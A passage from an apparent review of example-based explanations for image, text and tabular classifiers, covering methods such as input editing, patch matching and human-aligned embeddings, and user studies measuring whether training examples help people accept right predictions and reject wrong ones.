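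For text, Card and colleagues suggest also inspecting how much attention the network paid to each word in a pair of sentences. That would help show how the sentences were alike, but it is a form of feature attribution, which examples were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Editing the case and watching the neighbours

A user can test her guess about what the model treats as similar by editing the new case. The heartbeat study, *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, included an editor for this. After the physicians and medical students had classified heartbeats with and without neighbours, they did a third round in which they could also amplify, dampen, stretch or compress all or part of the trace. The researchers had chosen these four edits with a cardiologist. After each edit, the system looked up the heartbeat's neighbours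 again and drew lines to show which of the original ones remained. In the researchers' other prototype, for drawings, erasing the inner rings of an onion changed its neighbours to almost all blueberries.

Ten of the 14 participants used the editor to test a specific guess. One thought the model had classified a heartbeat as ventricular ectopic, a type of irregular beat, because the beat was narrow. The participant stretched the beat, saw more normal neighbours appear, and became more confident in the prediction. But another participant had said that the main spike in such a beat should be broad, which seems to be the opposite rule. The editor can therefore confirm that a model follows a user's rule even if the rule is wrong.

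With the editor, participants agreed with 50% of the wrong predictions and 67% of the correct ones, almost the same as with neighbours alone. So there is no sign that editing helped them catch more errors, though they always used the editor last.

Five participants sometimes could not make sense of what an edit did. This usually happened when they expected the neighbours to shift towards an irregular type but saw them become more normal instead. About 89% of the training heartbeats were normal, and the model had learned the rarer types less well. The medical students often couldn't think of anything to test.

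Users of the editor ask questions in their own terms, so nobody has to interpret the network's internal features. The editor can also rule out a guess without revealing the right answer. If the doctor erased the haze from the new X-ray and films A, B and C stayed on the screen, she would know that the haze wasn't the reason they appeared. To discover the mark, she would have to think of erasing it, and the designer would have to provide a tool for that. An editor with only the four heartbeat edits would not let her erase it.

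### Linking the regions that match

Another remedy is to show which parts of two images the model compared. Nguyen and colleagues built two classifiers that do this. The one called CHM-Corr works as follows:

1. It finds the 50 training images most similar to the new image as a whole.
2. It divides the new image into a grid of 49 patches and finds the matching patch in each training image.
3. It picks out the important patches in the new image and adds up the similarity of the five best-matching pairs.
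4. It ranks the 50 images by this total and predicts the most common label among the top 20.

The user sees up to five images of the predicted class, with boxes around the matching patches. The boxes accurately show what determined the ranking, because the program ordered the images by those pairs of patches. They don't explain how the program chose the shortlist in the first step, which still compares whole images. In the X-ray case, all 50 films on the shortlist could already have the mark before the program compared any patches.

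About 60 people tested each display, and each person judged 30 predictions. Overall, about half of the predictions were right. The table gives the results for birds. The figure for right predictions with nearest images is calculated from the other two in its row.

| Display | Wrong predictions rejected | Right predictions accepted | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 41% | 90% | 65.5% |
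| Nearest images | 33% | 96% | 64.8% |
| Images with matching regions | 53% | 86% | 69.7% |

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of the boxes by hiding them from another group that used the same classifier. This group scored 65.7%. With the second classifier, which calculates patch matches differently, people scored 67.6% with boxes and 64.1% without. The boxes seem to have helped with birds.

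They made no significant difference for photographs of everyday objects. People who saw no examples did best, with 81.6%, while the two groups with boxes scored 77.2% and 78.9%. The groups again saw different images and predictions, but most people need little help to recognise everyday objects such as toasters.

The boxes show which regions the model compared, but not what made them similar. Two boxed wings might match in colour, pattern or shape, and users still cannot tell which, as with whole images. The model may also choose patches that a birdwatcher would not, including background. When the researchers made it compare five standard body parts instead, such as the beak and tail, its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.5%. Boxes on uninformative patches may help users, since Nguyen and colleagues suspect that they made people more doubtful. But users have to judge whether each region is sensible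 to compare, much as they would with feature attribution.

A later interface lets users choose the patches themselves, so someone who sees a box on the sky can move it to the bird. This control did not always help users and the model classify images more accurately together (*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always improve human-AI team's classification accuracy*, 2024).

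### Showing examples from other classes

The doctor could also discover her mistake from film D without learning anything about the mark. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a type of display that would have included such a film. It shows the nearest training image from each of the five classes the model ranks as most probable, so a user can compare the predicted bird with the next most probable ones. A comparison group saw five images from the predicted class only.

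The 27 people who saw rival classes rejected 49% of the wrong predictions, compared with 22% for the 33 people who saw only the predicted class. They also accepted fewer of the right ones, 80% versus 91%. Overall, they judged 64.6% of the predictions correctly, compared with 54.6% for the other group.

This display gives the user evidence against her own explanation. With film D on the screen, the doctor would see that a healthy patient can have just as much haze. She still wouldn't learn what the model's explanation would be, but she also wouldn't have to interpret any features, because the display adds no heat map or boxes.

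Seeing rival classes or matching regions made people more doubtful of right predictions as well as wrong ones. That helps in experiments where half the predictions are wrong, but the bird classifiers are right more than 80% of the time. If people kept the same success rates at the classifiers' normal accuracy, those who saw rival classes would judge about 76% of predictions correctly, compared with 83% for those who saw only the predicted class. Those who saw matching regions would judge about 81% correctly, compared with 87% for those who saw plain nearest images. These rough figures suggest that the benefit depends on how often the model is wrong, as in Chen and colleagues' study. It also depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to reject a correct prediction.

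### Marking what mattered in a training image

CHM-Corr replaces the original network's output with its own prediction. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, developed a way to mark regions for an ordinary network. They first score each training image by the cosine similarity of its gradient and the new image's, the measure that did best in Hanawa and colleagues' tests. They then calculate how the score would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly:

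map = ∂ cos(g_new, g_train) / ∂x_train

Here g_new and g_train are the gradients of the loss on the two images, and x_train is the training image's pixels. The result is a heat map on the training image that also depends on the new image. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map highlighted the person when the new image was of a person and the dog when it was of a dog.

In a case much like the X-ray one, Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of every training image that contained sheep. The network then often misclassified sheep without a square as cows. Ordinary feature attribution on one such photograph highlighted the sheep, because there was no square. The attribution map for the most influential training image highlighted the square. A similar map for film A would probably show the doctor the scanner mark. It would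 be less helpful if the two scanners differed in overall contrast, since no single region would stand out.

The researchers describe their main numerical check as masking training images and retraining, but they retrained for only one extra step. They trained a small network on photographs of ten kinds of object and set aside 10% of the training images. For each of 50 test images, they picked the 20 set-aside images scored as most helpful. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each, replaced the rest with the average colour, and took one training step on the result. If the map of pixel scores is right, this step should reduce the loss on the test image more than a step using the same number of random pixels.

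Keeping the highest-scoring pixels usually lowered the loss more than keeping random ones. With 10% of the pixels, the loss fell by an average of 0.156 for the highest-scoring pixels and 0.083 for random ones. With 20%, it fell by 0.078 for the highest-scoring pixels and rose by 0.083 for random ones. At 70% there was no clear difference. The benefit didn't grow steadily as more of the highest-scoring pixels were added, so covering part of an image probably disturbs the training step itself. The network had never trained on these images before the test, so the results support using the map as a guide to what the network would learn next from an image. They don't establish that the map shows what the network had already learned from the images behind a prediction.

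More plainly than the other remedies, this one brings back the kind of work that examples were meant to avoid, because the user has to interpret a heat map for every training image on the screen. Bacha and George note that some such maps look much the same after the network's parameters are scrambled, and they didn't test whether users understand theirs. This remedy may suit developers looking for a fault better than doctors with a patient waiting.

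### Training the network on people's judgements of similarity

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, tried to make the network's notion of similarity match the user's. They showed people a reference image and two others, and asked which of the two looked more like the reference. They collected 4,000 answers for photographs of butterflies and moths and 2,000 for chest X-rays. They then trained a network to classify the images and match these answers at the same time, giving the two goals equal importance. For each answer, the penalty is

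max(d(reference, chosen) − d(reference, rejected) + 1, 0)

where d is the distance between two embeddings. If the chosen image is at distance 2.0 and the rejected one at 2.5, the penalty is 0.5. It disappears once the chosen image is closer by at least 1.

To test the embedding, Liu and colleagues showed lay participants a new image and one training example from each of the two classes, but not the model's prediction. The table gives the share of images that participants classified correctly.

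| Examples shown | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest in an ordinary network's embedding | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest in the new embedding | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The improvement is large. The ordinary network's neighbours were no better than random examples for X-rays and much worse for butterflies, although the network was about 97% accurate on both tasks. An embedding that works very well for classification can evidently be useless for choosing examples that help people. For X-rays, though, even the participants with the best examples would have done better if they had accepted the ordinary network's answer.

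The reason the new examples helped so much is less clear. When people compared the nearest examples of the same class from the two embeddings, they preferred the new one only 53% of the time for butterflies and 52% for X-rays, and the X-ray result was indistinguishable from chance. The benefit probably came from the contrast between the two examples on the screen, since a participant only needs the one from the correct class to look more similar than the other one.

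Liu and colleagues warn against a simpler approach, in which one model makes the prediction and another, trained only to imitate human judgments of similarity, chooses the examples. They write that this "becomes persuasion rather than justification". One of their simulations shows how persuasive examples can be. It used pictures of two fictional insect species that differed in head and body size, and a simulated user who looked only at tail length and texture, which were unrelated to species. The user was shown the nearest example of the predicted class and the most distant example of the other. With the new embedding, the user chose the predicted class every time. The predictions were all correct, but the user agreed with them for irrelevant reasons and would presumably have agreed with wrong ones too.

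Using one embedding both to predict and to find similar examples reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. A separate output layer still makes the prediction, and it can rely on parts of the embedding that hardly affect which examples are nearest. In the X-ray case, people judging similarity would probably ignore the scanner mark, so training on their judgments would bring films with similar lungs closer together. But the output layer could still use the mark. The doctor would then see more convincing examples of haze even though the prediction still depended little on haze.

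With this remedy, the user doesn't have to interpret any features, but she is less likely to notice a mismatch. A designer could guard against that by letting the nearest examples vote on the prediction, as in a wrapper box. The mark could then affect the prediction only by changing which X-rays are nearest. The designer should also ask radiologists to judge how similar the X-rays are, because Liu and colleagues' participants had only brief instructions and a quiz on how to read them, and may have judged by whatever stood out.

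## Experiments on telling right predictions from wrong ones

People who can't tell why a model treats two cases as alike might still be able to use training examples to decide which predictions to accept. Researchers have tested this on photographs, hotel reviews and loan applications, with far more participants than Chen and colleagues' 26. The results look contradictory, partly because the models were wrong much more often in some experiments than in others. Anything that makes people agree with a model more often will raise their score if the model is usually right and lower it if the model is usually wrong, even if their ability to spot errors stays the same.

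### Objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 people without special training to accept or reject an image classifier's labels for photographs. About half judged ImageNet photographs, which cover 1,000 kinds of object and animal, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Two of the three researchers later tested the displays with matching regions.

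Every participant saw a photograph, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gave to that label. One group saw nothing else. Three groups also saw a heatmap, made by a different method for each group, and a fifth group saw the three nearest training photographs in the network's embedding. One heatmap method did not use the classifier and marked the most prominent object in the picture, so it served as a check on the other two.

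For each data set, the researchers chose 150 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly and 150 that it had labelled wrongly. They added 150 adversarial images, which are photographs with small pixel changes that make the classifier mislabel them. Two thirds of the labels were therefore wrong, and someone who accepted every label would have scored 33%. The table gives the average share of correct decisions.

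| Display | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Heatmap (GradCAM) | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Heatmap (extremal perturbation) | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap (most prominent object) | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Neighbours gave the best result on ImageNet and nearly the worst on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues report that neighbours did significantly better on ImageNet than GradCAM and the prominent-object heatmap, but they report no significant difference from confidence alone. On dogs, neighbours did significantly worse than confidence alone.

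Before each question, every participant, including those in the confidence-only group, read a short definition of the predicted class and looked at three random training photographs from it, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly with high confidence. The experiment therefore measured what the three nearest examples added to three random ones. It can't show how much worse people would do with no examples.

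The researchers also chose all the neighbours from the predicted class. If the classifier labelled a bird as a lorikeet, the participant saw three lorikeets, whether or not the bird was one. The neighbours' labels always matched the prediction, so the neighbours could give participants a reason to doubt it only by looking different from the new photograph.

### Why neighbours helped with objects but not with dogs

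The results are easier to understand with right and wrong predictions separated. These figures leave out the adversarial images.

| Photographs and display | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, confidence alone | 85.62% | 60.80% |
| ImageNet, neighbours | 89.28% | 63.33% |
| Dogs, confidence alone | 75.14% | 41.71% |
| Dogs, neighbours | 79.56% | 33.01% |

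On ImageNet, people who saw neighbours made better decisions about both right and wrong predictions. On dogs, they accepted more right predictions and more wrong ones, 73.40% of all predictions compared with 66.67% for people who saw confidence alone.

The likely reason is that people could see when an ImageNet neighbour didn't match. In one example, the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. Lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters lack, so even someone who had never heard of either bird could notice the difference. A wrongly predicted dog breed often looks almost the same as the right one. Nguyen and colleagues mention mountain dogs and Gordon setters, which most people would struggle to tell apart. They had also removed the few dog photographs that the classifier had not labelled as dogs, so every remaining mistake was a confusion between breeds. Three photographs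 of a similar breed would then seem to confirm the wrong prediction.

By calculation from the averages, people rejected about 68% of the false labels on the adversarial dog images with confidence alone and about 58% with neighbours. This gap accounts for roughly three quarters of the neighbours' overall deficit on dogs. Few people outside an experiment would see so many altered photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated how people would do on the original dog photographs. They sorted the unaltered test images by the classifier's confidence and whether it was right, then weighted each set of images by how common such images are in the full data set. This reversed the ranking of the displays. People shown neighbours scored 82.88%, higher than people shown any other display, while the groups of people shown confidence alone or heatmaps all scored below the classifier's own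 81.14%.

That score of 81.14% comes from a simple rule of accepting a label if the classifier's confidence is at least 50% and rejecting it otherwise. Accepting every label would have scored about 77%. Participants could see the confidence, so they could have used the rule and scored only 1.7 points less than the group that saw neighbours. Each group of images received only about 100 judgements per display, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

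The reversal happened because neighbours made people more willing to accept the classifier's labels, and most of the labels for ordinary photographs were right. It doesn't mean that people were better at telling breeds apart. The classifier correctly labels about 71% of the original dog photographs with high confidence. People accepted 97% of these labels with neighbours and 87% with confidence alone, which was enough to put neighbours ahead. They also accepted more of the wrong labels that the classifier gave with low confidence, 44% with neighbours and 33% with confidence alone. In both groups, the acceptance rates for these right and wrong labels were about 54 percentage points apart.

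The same adjustment changes the ImageNet results less. The confidence rule scored 80.79%, and people who saw only the classifier's confidence scored 84.79%. Showing neighbours as well added about four points, but the best heatmap did about as well. Neighbours had a clearer advantage on hard photographs, where the classifier was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. People who saw neighbours judged 65% of these correctly, compared with 60% for the next best display. One such photograph showed partly hidden African hunting dogs, and only the group that saw clear pictures of the species correctly accepted the label.

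### Machine-learning experts

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The six who used neighbours averaged 76.67%, and the five who used GradCAM averaged 68.00%. The groups are tiny, and no expert saw confidence alone. The experts who used neighbours did hardly better than lay participants who used them, who averaged 76.08%, so knowing how nearest-neighbour search works evidently doesn't help much with recognising what an image shows.

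Knowledge of the subject might help more, but the only evidence here is participants' own reports, before each question, of whether they knew the class. With neighbours, they scored 76% on ImageNet classes they said they knew and 74% on the others. On dogs, they scored 56% on breeds they said they knew and 58% on the rest. Someone who says they know what a Gordon setter is may not be able to pick one out, so we can infer little from these scores about how a dog breeder would do.

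### Hotel reviews and random highlights

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked participants to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, a task people can hardly do unaided. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers had invented the deceptive ones. The model, a support vector machine that used the words in each review, classified 87% of new reviews correctly.

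Participants saw the two training reviews most similar to the new review, one genuine and one deceptive, each with its label. One example therefore always contradicted the prediction. Participants could not infer the answer from the labels alone, so they had to decide which example the new review resembled more.

Each display went to 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each.

| Display | Correct decisions |
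|---|---|
| Review alone | 51.1% |
| Review and prediction | 61.9% |
| Review, prediction and two examples | 69.7% |
| Review, prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Review, prediction and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Model alone | 87.0% |

Examples shown without the model's prediction did not significantly improve performance over the review alone. They seem to have helped a good deal when shown with a prediction, though everyone would have done better by always following the model.

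In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed the data and estimated the gain in accuracy at 0.08 for examples, 0.10 for heatmaps and 0.07 for random heatmaps. These gains are relative to showing the review with the prediction, since the original accuracy was 69.7% with examples and 61.9% without them, a difference of 7.8 points. Relative to showing the review alone, the gain with examples would be 18.6 points, but more than half of that came from the prediction.

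The random heatmaps highlighted ten words chosen at random, so they contained no information about the review or the model, yet they raised accuracy almost as much as the examples did. The 95% intervals, 0.04 to 0.11 for examples and 0.03 to 0.10 for random heatmaps, overlap almost completely.

People probably did better with the random heatmap because they followed the model more often. Participants followed 73.4% of predictions with a random heatmap and 78.7% with a real one. If they had chosen which predictions to follow at random, those rates would have given accuracies of 67.3% and 71.2%. Their actual accuracies were about 69% and 72.5%, so their ability to pick out the wrong predictions added only one or two points. The real heatmap increased agreement significantly more than the random one, so its content had some effect.

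Lai and Tan also found that people tended to follow right predictions more often than wrong ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant when people were shown examples. In a further test, people made significantly better decisions when they were falsely told that the model was only 50% accurate than when they were told nothing about its accuracy. Since that statement gave them no reason to trust the model, the result makes it more plausible that adding almost anything to a prediction can make people more inclined to follow it.

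Two labelled reviews picked at random would have been a better control for the examples than a random heatmap, because two extra reviews take much longer to read than ten coloured words. Without that control, the experiment can't show how much of the eight-point gain came from the reviews being similar to the new one.

### What an ideal reasoner would gain

Guo and colleagues propose judging an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. To find out how much improvement is possible, they imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often every combination of evidence and truth occurs. This reasoner always takes the action with the best expected result. With information V, the reasoner's average score is

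R(V) = E[ max over a of E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

Here s is the truth (such as whether a mole is malignant), a is an action, and u(a, s) is the score for taking action a when the truth is s. The inner expectation is an action's average score given the information. The reasoner picks the action with the highest average score, and the outer expectation averages that score over all cases.

If a program calculates an explanation z from the input x and the prediction ŷ, the ideal reasoner gains nothing from seeing it:

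R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

The reasoner can already work out the explanation z from x and ŷ, so seeing z doesn't change the probabilities or the best action. For the same reason, even the prediction is useless to an ideal reasoner who can see everything the model used. An explanation can therefore help only by making it easier for people with limited reasoning to use information they already have. For example, a doctor might notice the dark rim of a mole only after seeing a similar melanoma.

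This result applies less directly to training examples than to heatmaps, because a program that looks up neighbours uses the training data as well as the new case. The ideal reasoner still learns nothing from the neighbours, but only because we assumed it knows exactly how moles relate to diagnoses. A real doctor doesn't know this, so a labelled neighbour can teach her a fact about moles that she couldn't have worked out from the photograph and the prediction. Guo and colleagues discuss people who don't know how the evidence relates to the truth, and conclude that an explanation can help them only if it directly conveys something about the truth. The known diagnosis of a similar mole does this, but an unlabelled heatmap doesn't.

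### Three values of an explanation

From this ideal, Guo and colleagues derive three measures. Suppose 60 of 100 moles are benign, and we count correct diagnoses.

| Who decides | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| An ideal reasoner who knows only that 60 are benign | 60 |
| A doctor with the photographs and predictions | 75 |
| The same doctor with training examples as well | 79 |
| An ideal reasoner with the photographs | 90 |

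- The theoretical value is the most that anyone could gain from the evidence in each case, which is 90 − 60 = 30.
- The human-complementary value is how much of that gain the doctor's unexplained decisions leave unused, which is 90 − 75 = 15. Strictly, the comparison is with an ideal reasoner who sees only her decisions and knows how reliable they are, but here that reasoner would also get 75 right.
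- The behavioural value is the change when she actually receives the explanation, which is 79 − 75 = 4.

Here, the training examples raised the doctor's score by 4 out of a possible 15. If she had already been right on 89 moles, no explanation could have raised her score by more than one, and a disappointing result would be little evidence of whether the examples help.

The theoretical value is the same for every explanation, because it depends only on the decision and the evidence. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues also calculate how well an ideal reasoner would do with the explanation alone. For the hotel reviews, either the two examples or the heatmap would have given that reasoner 40% to 50% of the theoretical value. People's decisions without explanations contained about a fifth of that value. On these rough figures, the gain of 0.08 from examples is about a fifth of the improvement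 still possible.

Explanations could help much less in another experiment that they reanalysed, in which people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The highlighted words told people almost nothing they couldn't already see for themselves, and accuracy changed by between -0.02 and +0.01. A pilot test without explanations could have shown the experimenters beforehand that there was little room for explanations to help.

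Grouping the evidence differently could change the maximum score these calculations give. No two hotel reviews are identical, so an ideal reasoner who treated each as unique could memorise every answer and score 100%. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar reviews and checking that the groups work about as well on reviews set aside for testing. They also had to recreate the examples and heatmaps, because the original data doesn't record which ones each participant saw.

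A medical illustration in the same paper uses chest X-rays to decide whether a patient needs an invasive test for heart disease. An ideal reasoner could learn more about the diagnosis from the nearest X-ray alone than from a feature attribution, but far less from either than from the patient's own X-ray and records. None of the explanations added much to the human decisions, which the researchers derived by applying a rule to radiologists' reports. Unlike in the heartbeat study, no clinician looked at a neighbour, so the calculation can't show whether seeing one would help.

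### Loans, reoffending and forests

Similar cases are harder to compare at a glance in tables of data. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people, most with little experience of lending, to approve or reject loan applications. A random forest made the predictions. One group had no help, another saw the prediction with the model's confidence and overall accuracy, and four more groups saw all of this plus an explanation. The example-based explanation showed the three nearest applications in the training data and highlighted the details that differed from the new one.

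Examples had no measurable effect on accuracy or on how often people followed the model. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an application would have to change to get a different prediction, came closest to producing an improvement, but the result did not meet the study's threshold for significance.

The display showed the model's predictions for the three neighbours but not their true outcomes, so people had no warning when the model had been wrong about them. That warning accounted for most of the benefit in Chen and colleagues' study. Cau and Spano had expected that people might simply follow the majority of the three predictions. This would be a poor check, because a model that makes a mistake on one application may well make the same mistake on similar ones.

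The model was right on five of the eight applications in the main test (62.5%), but people who saw its predictions, with or without an explanation, decided only about 52% correctly on average and rejected only 23% of the wrong predictions. Eleven people said the examples made it quick and easy to compare applications, and eleven complained that the examples lacked detail or were hard to trust fully. Cau and Spano also report that in their earlier experiment on stock trading, examples led to more overreliance than the other explanations when the model was wrong but highly confident.

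*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared nearest neighbours with three other types of explanation, including feature attribution. Participants predicted either whether a defendant would reoffend, a subject they felt they knew something about, or what kind of forest grew on a plot of land, which was much less familiar. The researchers wanted explanations to help people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain and trust it to the right degree.

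On the familiar task, one form of feature attribution, which shows how much each feature contributed to the prediction, met more of these aims than the other explanations, including neighbours. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that many of the explanations met none of the aims on the unfamiliar task. The comparison may have been unfair to examples, because the researchers left out neighbours that the model had misclassified.

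### What the pooled evidence shows

Guo and colleagues support their doubts about explanations by citing *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of earlier research. It combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, though Guo and colleagues describe it as covering 370 studies. An effect size is a standardised difference in performance, and one experiment can supply several.

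As Guo and colleagues report, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and the AI performed together. But the analysis pooled all kinds of explanation, so it can't show whether training examples are better or worse than heatmaps.

Whether the people or the AI did better alone mattered more. People with AI tended to outperform both when the people were stronger, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own score. On birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. This may be because people who know a subject well are better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

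In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a successor in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, covering 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Most of the explanations were presumably text written by the AI, so the result provides little evidence about training examples.

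A narrower review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), includes only the 22 studies it found that measured appropriate reliance by people's behaviour. Explanations and other interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 used novices, which leaves very little evidence about professionals.

### Comparing the experiments

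None of these experiments varied the type of data, the users' expertise and the choice of examples separately, so any conclusion about which of them matters must be inferred by comparing studies that also differed in other ways. The last column compares each display with the same display without neighbours.

| Experiment | Users' knowledge | How the examples could cast doubt on a prediction | Share of predictions that were right | Change in accuracy |
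|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, ImageNet | Mostly familiar objects | By looking different | 33% | +3.6 points |
| Nguyen and colleagues, dogs | Few could tell similar breeds apart | By looking different | 33% | −4.5 points |
| Lai and Tan, hotel reviews | No better than chance alone | One example always had the other label | 87% | +7.8 points |
| Cau and Spano, loans | Little experience | By carrying a different prediction | 62.5% | No measurable effect |

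How often the model was right explains much of the pattern. Agreeing with the model more often helped people with hotel reviews, where 87% of predictions were right, and hurt them with dogs, where two thirds were wrong. The ImageNet result is stronger evidence that examples can help people recognise errors, because people shown neighbours accepted more of the right predictions and rejected more of the wrong ones.

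The type of data seems to matter less than whether users can see the differences that separate the classes. Both the gain on ImageNet and the loss on dogs came from experiments with photographs. Text and tables take more effort to compare, and people who read two extra hotel reviews without a prediction averaged 14.4 minutes on the task, longer than any other group. But a loan officer might compare two applications more easily than most people could compare photographs of two setters.

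Expertise probably helps for the same reason, though experts might also gain less because they would have caught more errors without help. The examples may be most useful to people who can recognise a difference when they see it but wouldn't have thought to look for it, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

Examples that can contradict the prediction seem useful only when people can interpret the contradiction. People could interpret it when shown Chen and colleagues' misclassified neighbours or the birds from rival classes, and both kinds of example helped them reject errors. With the hotel reviews, people always saw an opposing example, but most could not tell which of the two reviews was the better match.

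## How examples affect trust, satisfaction and the view of errors

People can like an explanation, find it convincing or feel that it helps them understand a model, and still accept the same wrong predictions as before. Many studies of training examples measured only these reactions, usually by asking people to rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 5. The reactions matter because a doctor who dislikes a program may stop using it. But they can mislead designers, since people sometimes prefer the display that helps them less.

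### Errors that seem less wrong

Ford and colleagues showed 349 people handwritten digits with a neural network's labels, some of which were wrong. One group also saw three similar training examples for each digit, chosen by a twin-system, while a comparison group saw none. Everyone rated how correct each label was.

In the first experiment, with 165 people, those who saw the examples gave wrong labels an average rating of 1.82, compared with 1.62 from those who didn't. In the second, with 184 people, the averages were 1.40 and 1.24. The examples made no clear difference to the ratings of correct labels, which isn't surprising, since most people can recognize a digit without help. They made no clear difference to overall trust in the network either.

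The number of errors did affect trust. Once more than about 4% of the labels were wrong, people trusted the network less and rated it as less correct and less reasonable. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of this work, covers three studies with error rates from 3% to 60% and reports that the decline began at 3%. Again, examples changed how people saw individual errors but didn't improve their trust in the network.

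These results don't support the idea that examples can restore trust in an inaccurate model. The 3% or 4% threshold may be specific to digits, though. People read digits almost perfectly, so they may be unusually harsh on a program that can't, and they might forgive more errors in a task they find difficult.

### Excusing an error or understanding it

The errors may have seemed less wrong because the examples, 0s that look like 6s, made it seem defensible to read a 6 as a 0. Or the examples may have helped people understand the mistake while leaving them sure that the digit was a 6.

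Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, favour the view that the examples helped people understand the errors, and write that people in the earlier studies still recognised them as errors. The averages are consistent with this, as they are all near the bottom of the scale, but they don't show how individual ratings changed. The difference of 0.20 in the first experiment could mean that one rating in five moved from 1 to 2, in which case nobody missed an error because of the examples. It could also mean that one rating in twenty moved from 1 to 5, in which case people missed an extra 5% of the errors.

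To tell these apart, researchers need to count how many errors people catch. Ford and Keane did this by treating a rating of 4 or 5 as accepting the label and a rating of 1 or 2 as rejecting it. Comparing the counts for people who saw examples and people who didn't would show whether examples lead people to miss errors. They couldn't make that comparison because all 96 participants saw examples.

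It compared familiar digits with unfamiliar ones instead. The participants, all native English speakers, judged 21 labels for ordinary digits and 21 for numerals in Kannada, a language of southern India. Nine labels in each set were wrong. Before each set, participants saw an average image of every numeral with its name. They still found it harder to tell right labels from wrong ones in Kannada, and they took longer. So we can't infer from people's slight leniency towards misread digits how lenient they would be when they can't check the answer themselves, which is when they would most need the explanation. *Effects of Error & Expertise on Example-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a doctoral thesis from Dublin, continues this work with a method that alters the neighbours a user sees, meant to help people deal with errors and unfamiliar material.

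Counting the errors people catch would show whether examples do harm, but not whether people understand the errors. To test understanding, researchers could ask separately whether a label is correct and whether the error is reasonable, as Kenny and colleagues did. They could also show some participants three ordinary 0s that look nothing like the 6 the network misread as a 0. If the error seemed just as reasonable to those participants, they would be reacting to the presence of examples, because ordinary 0s don't explain the error. People who understand why the network misread one digit should also be better at predicting which other digits it will misread.

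Participants' remarks in another study suggest that people can excuse an AI's error when they understand it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked 11 people to think aloud while they used an AI's advice to judge how much fat was in plates of food. Participants expressed less distrust after an error they thought was reasonable for an AI to make. An error that didn't fit the pattern reduced trust more. One participant, who had decided that the AI went by shape and colour, couldn't see why it failed on one dessert after recognising others.

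The researchers had simulated the AI and planted its errors, so the participant had worked out a theory of a program that didn't exist. People may well forgive an error because they think they understand it, but their sense of understanding is weak evidence that they do.

### Examples of the intended answer or of similar ones

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied how examples affect people's opinion of a model that has just failed. They added examples to QuickDraw, an online game in which a neural network tries to guess what the player is drawing, and collected the reactions of 1,150 players. Players can spot the network's errors without help because they know what they meant to draw.

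Some players saw training drawings of the thing they had meant to draw, which the researchers call normative explanations. Others saw drawings from similar classes, called comparative explanations. For instance, if the network failed to recognise a bicycle, a normative explanation would show other people's drawings of bicycles, and a comparative one might show spectacles, which also have two circles joined by a line.

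When the network failed, players who saw normative examples felt they understood it better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples didn't always improve people's opinion of the network. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and may have surprised people.

The normative examples show the kind of drawing the network recognises as a bicycle, so a player can see how hers differs. This can help her draw one the network will recognise, but it can also make the error seem to be her drawing's fault rather than the network's. A comparative example comes closer to showing what the network confused the drawing with. If Cai and colleagues' explanation is right, people reacted less warmly to comparative examples because they revealed a real weakness in the network. The study measured how well people felt they understood the network and how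 capable they thought it was, so we can't tell whether either group learned to predict what it would recognise.

### What people find convincing
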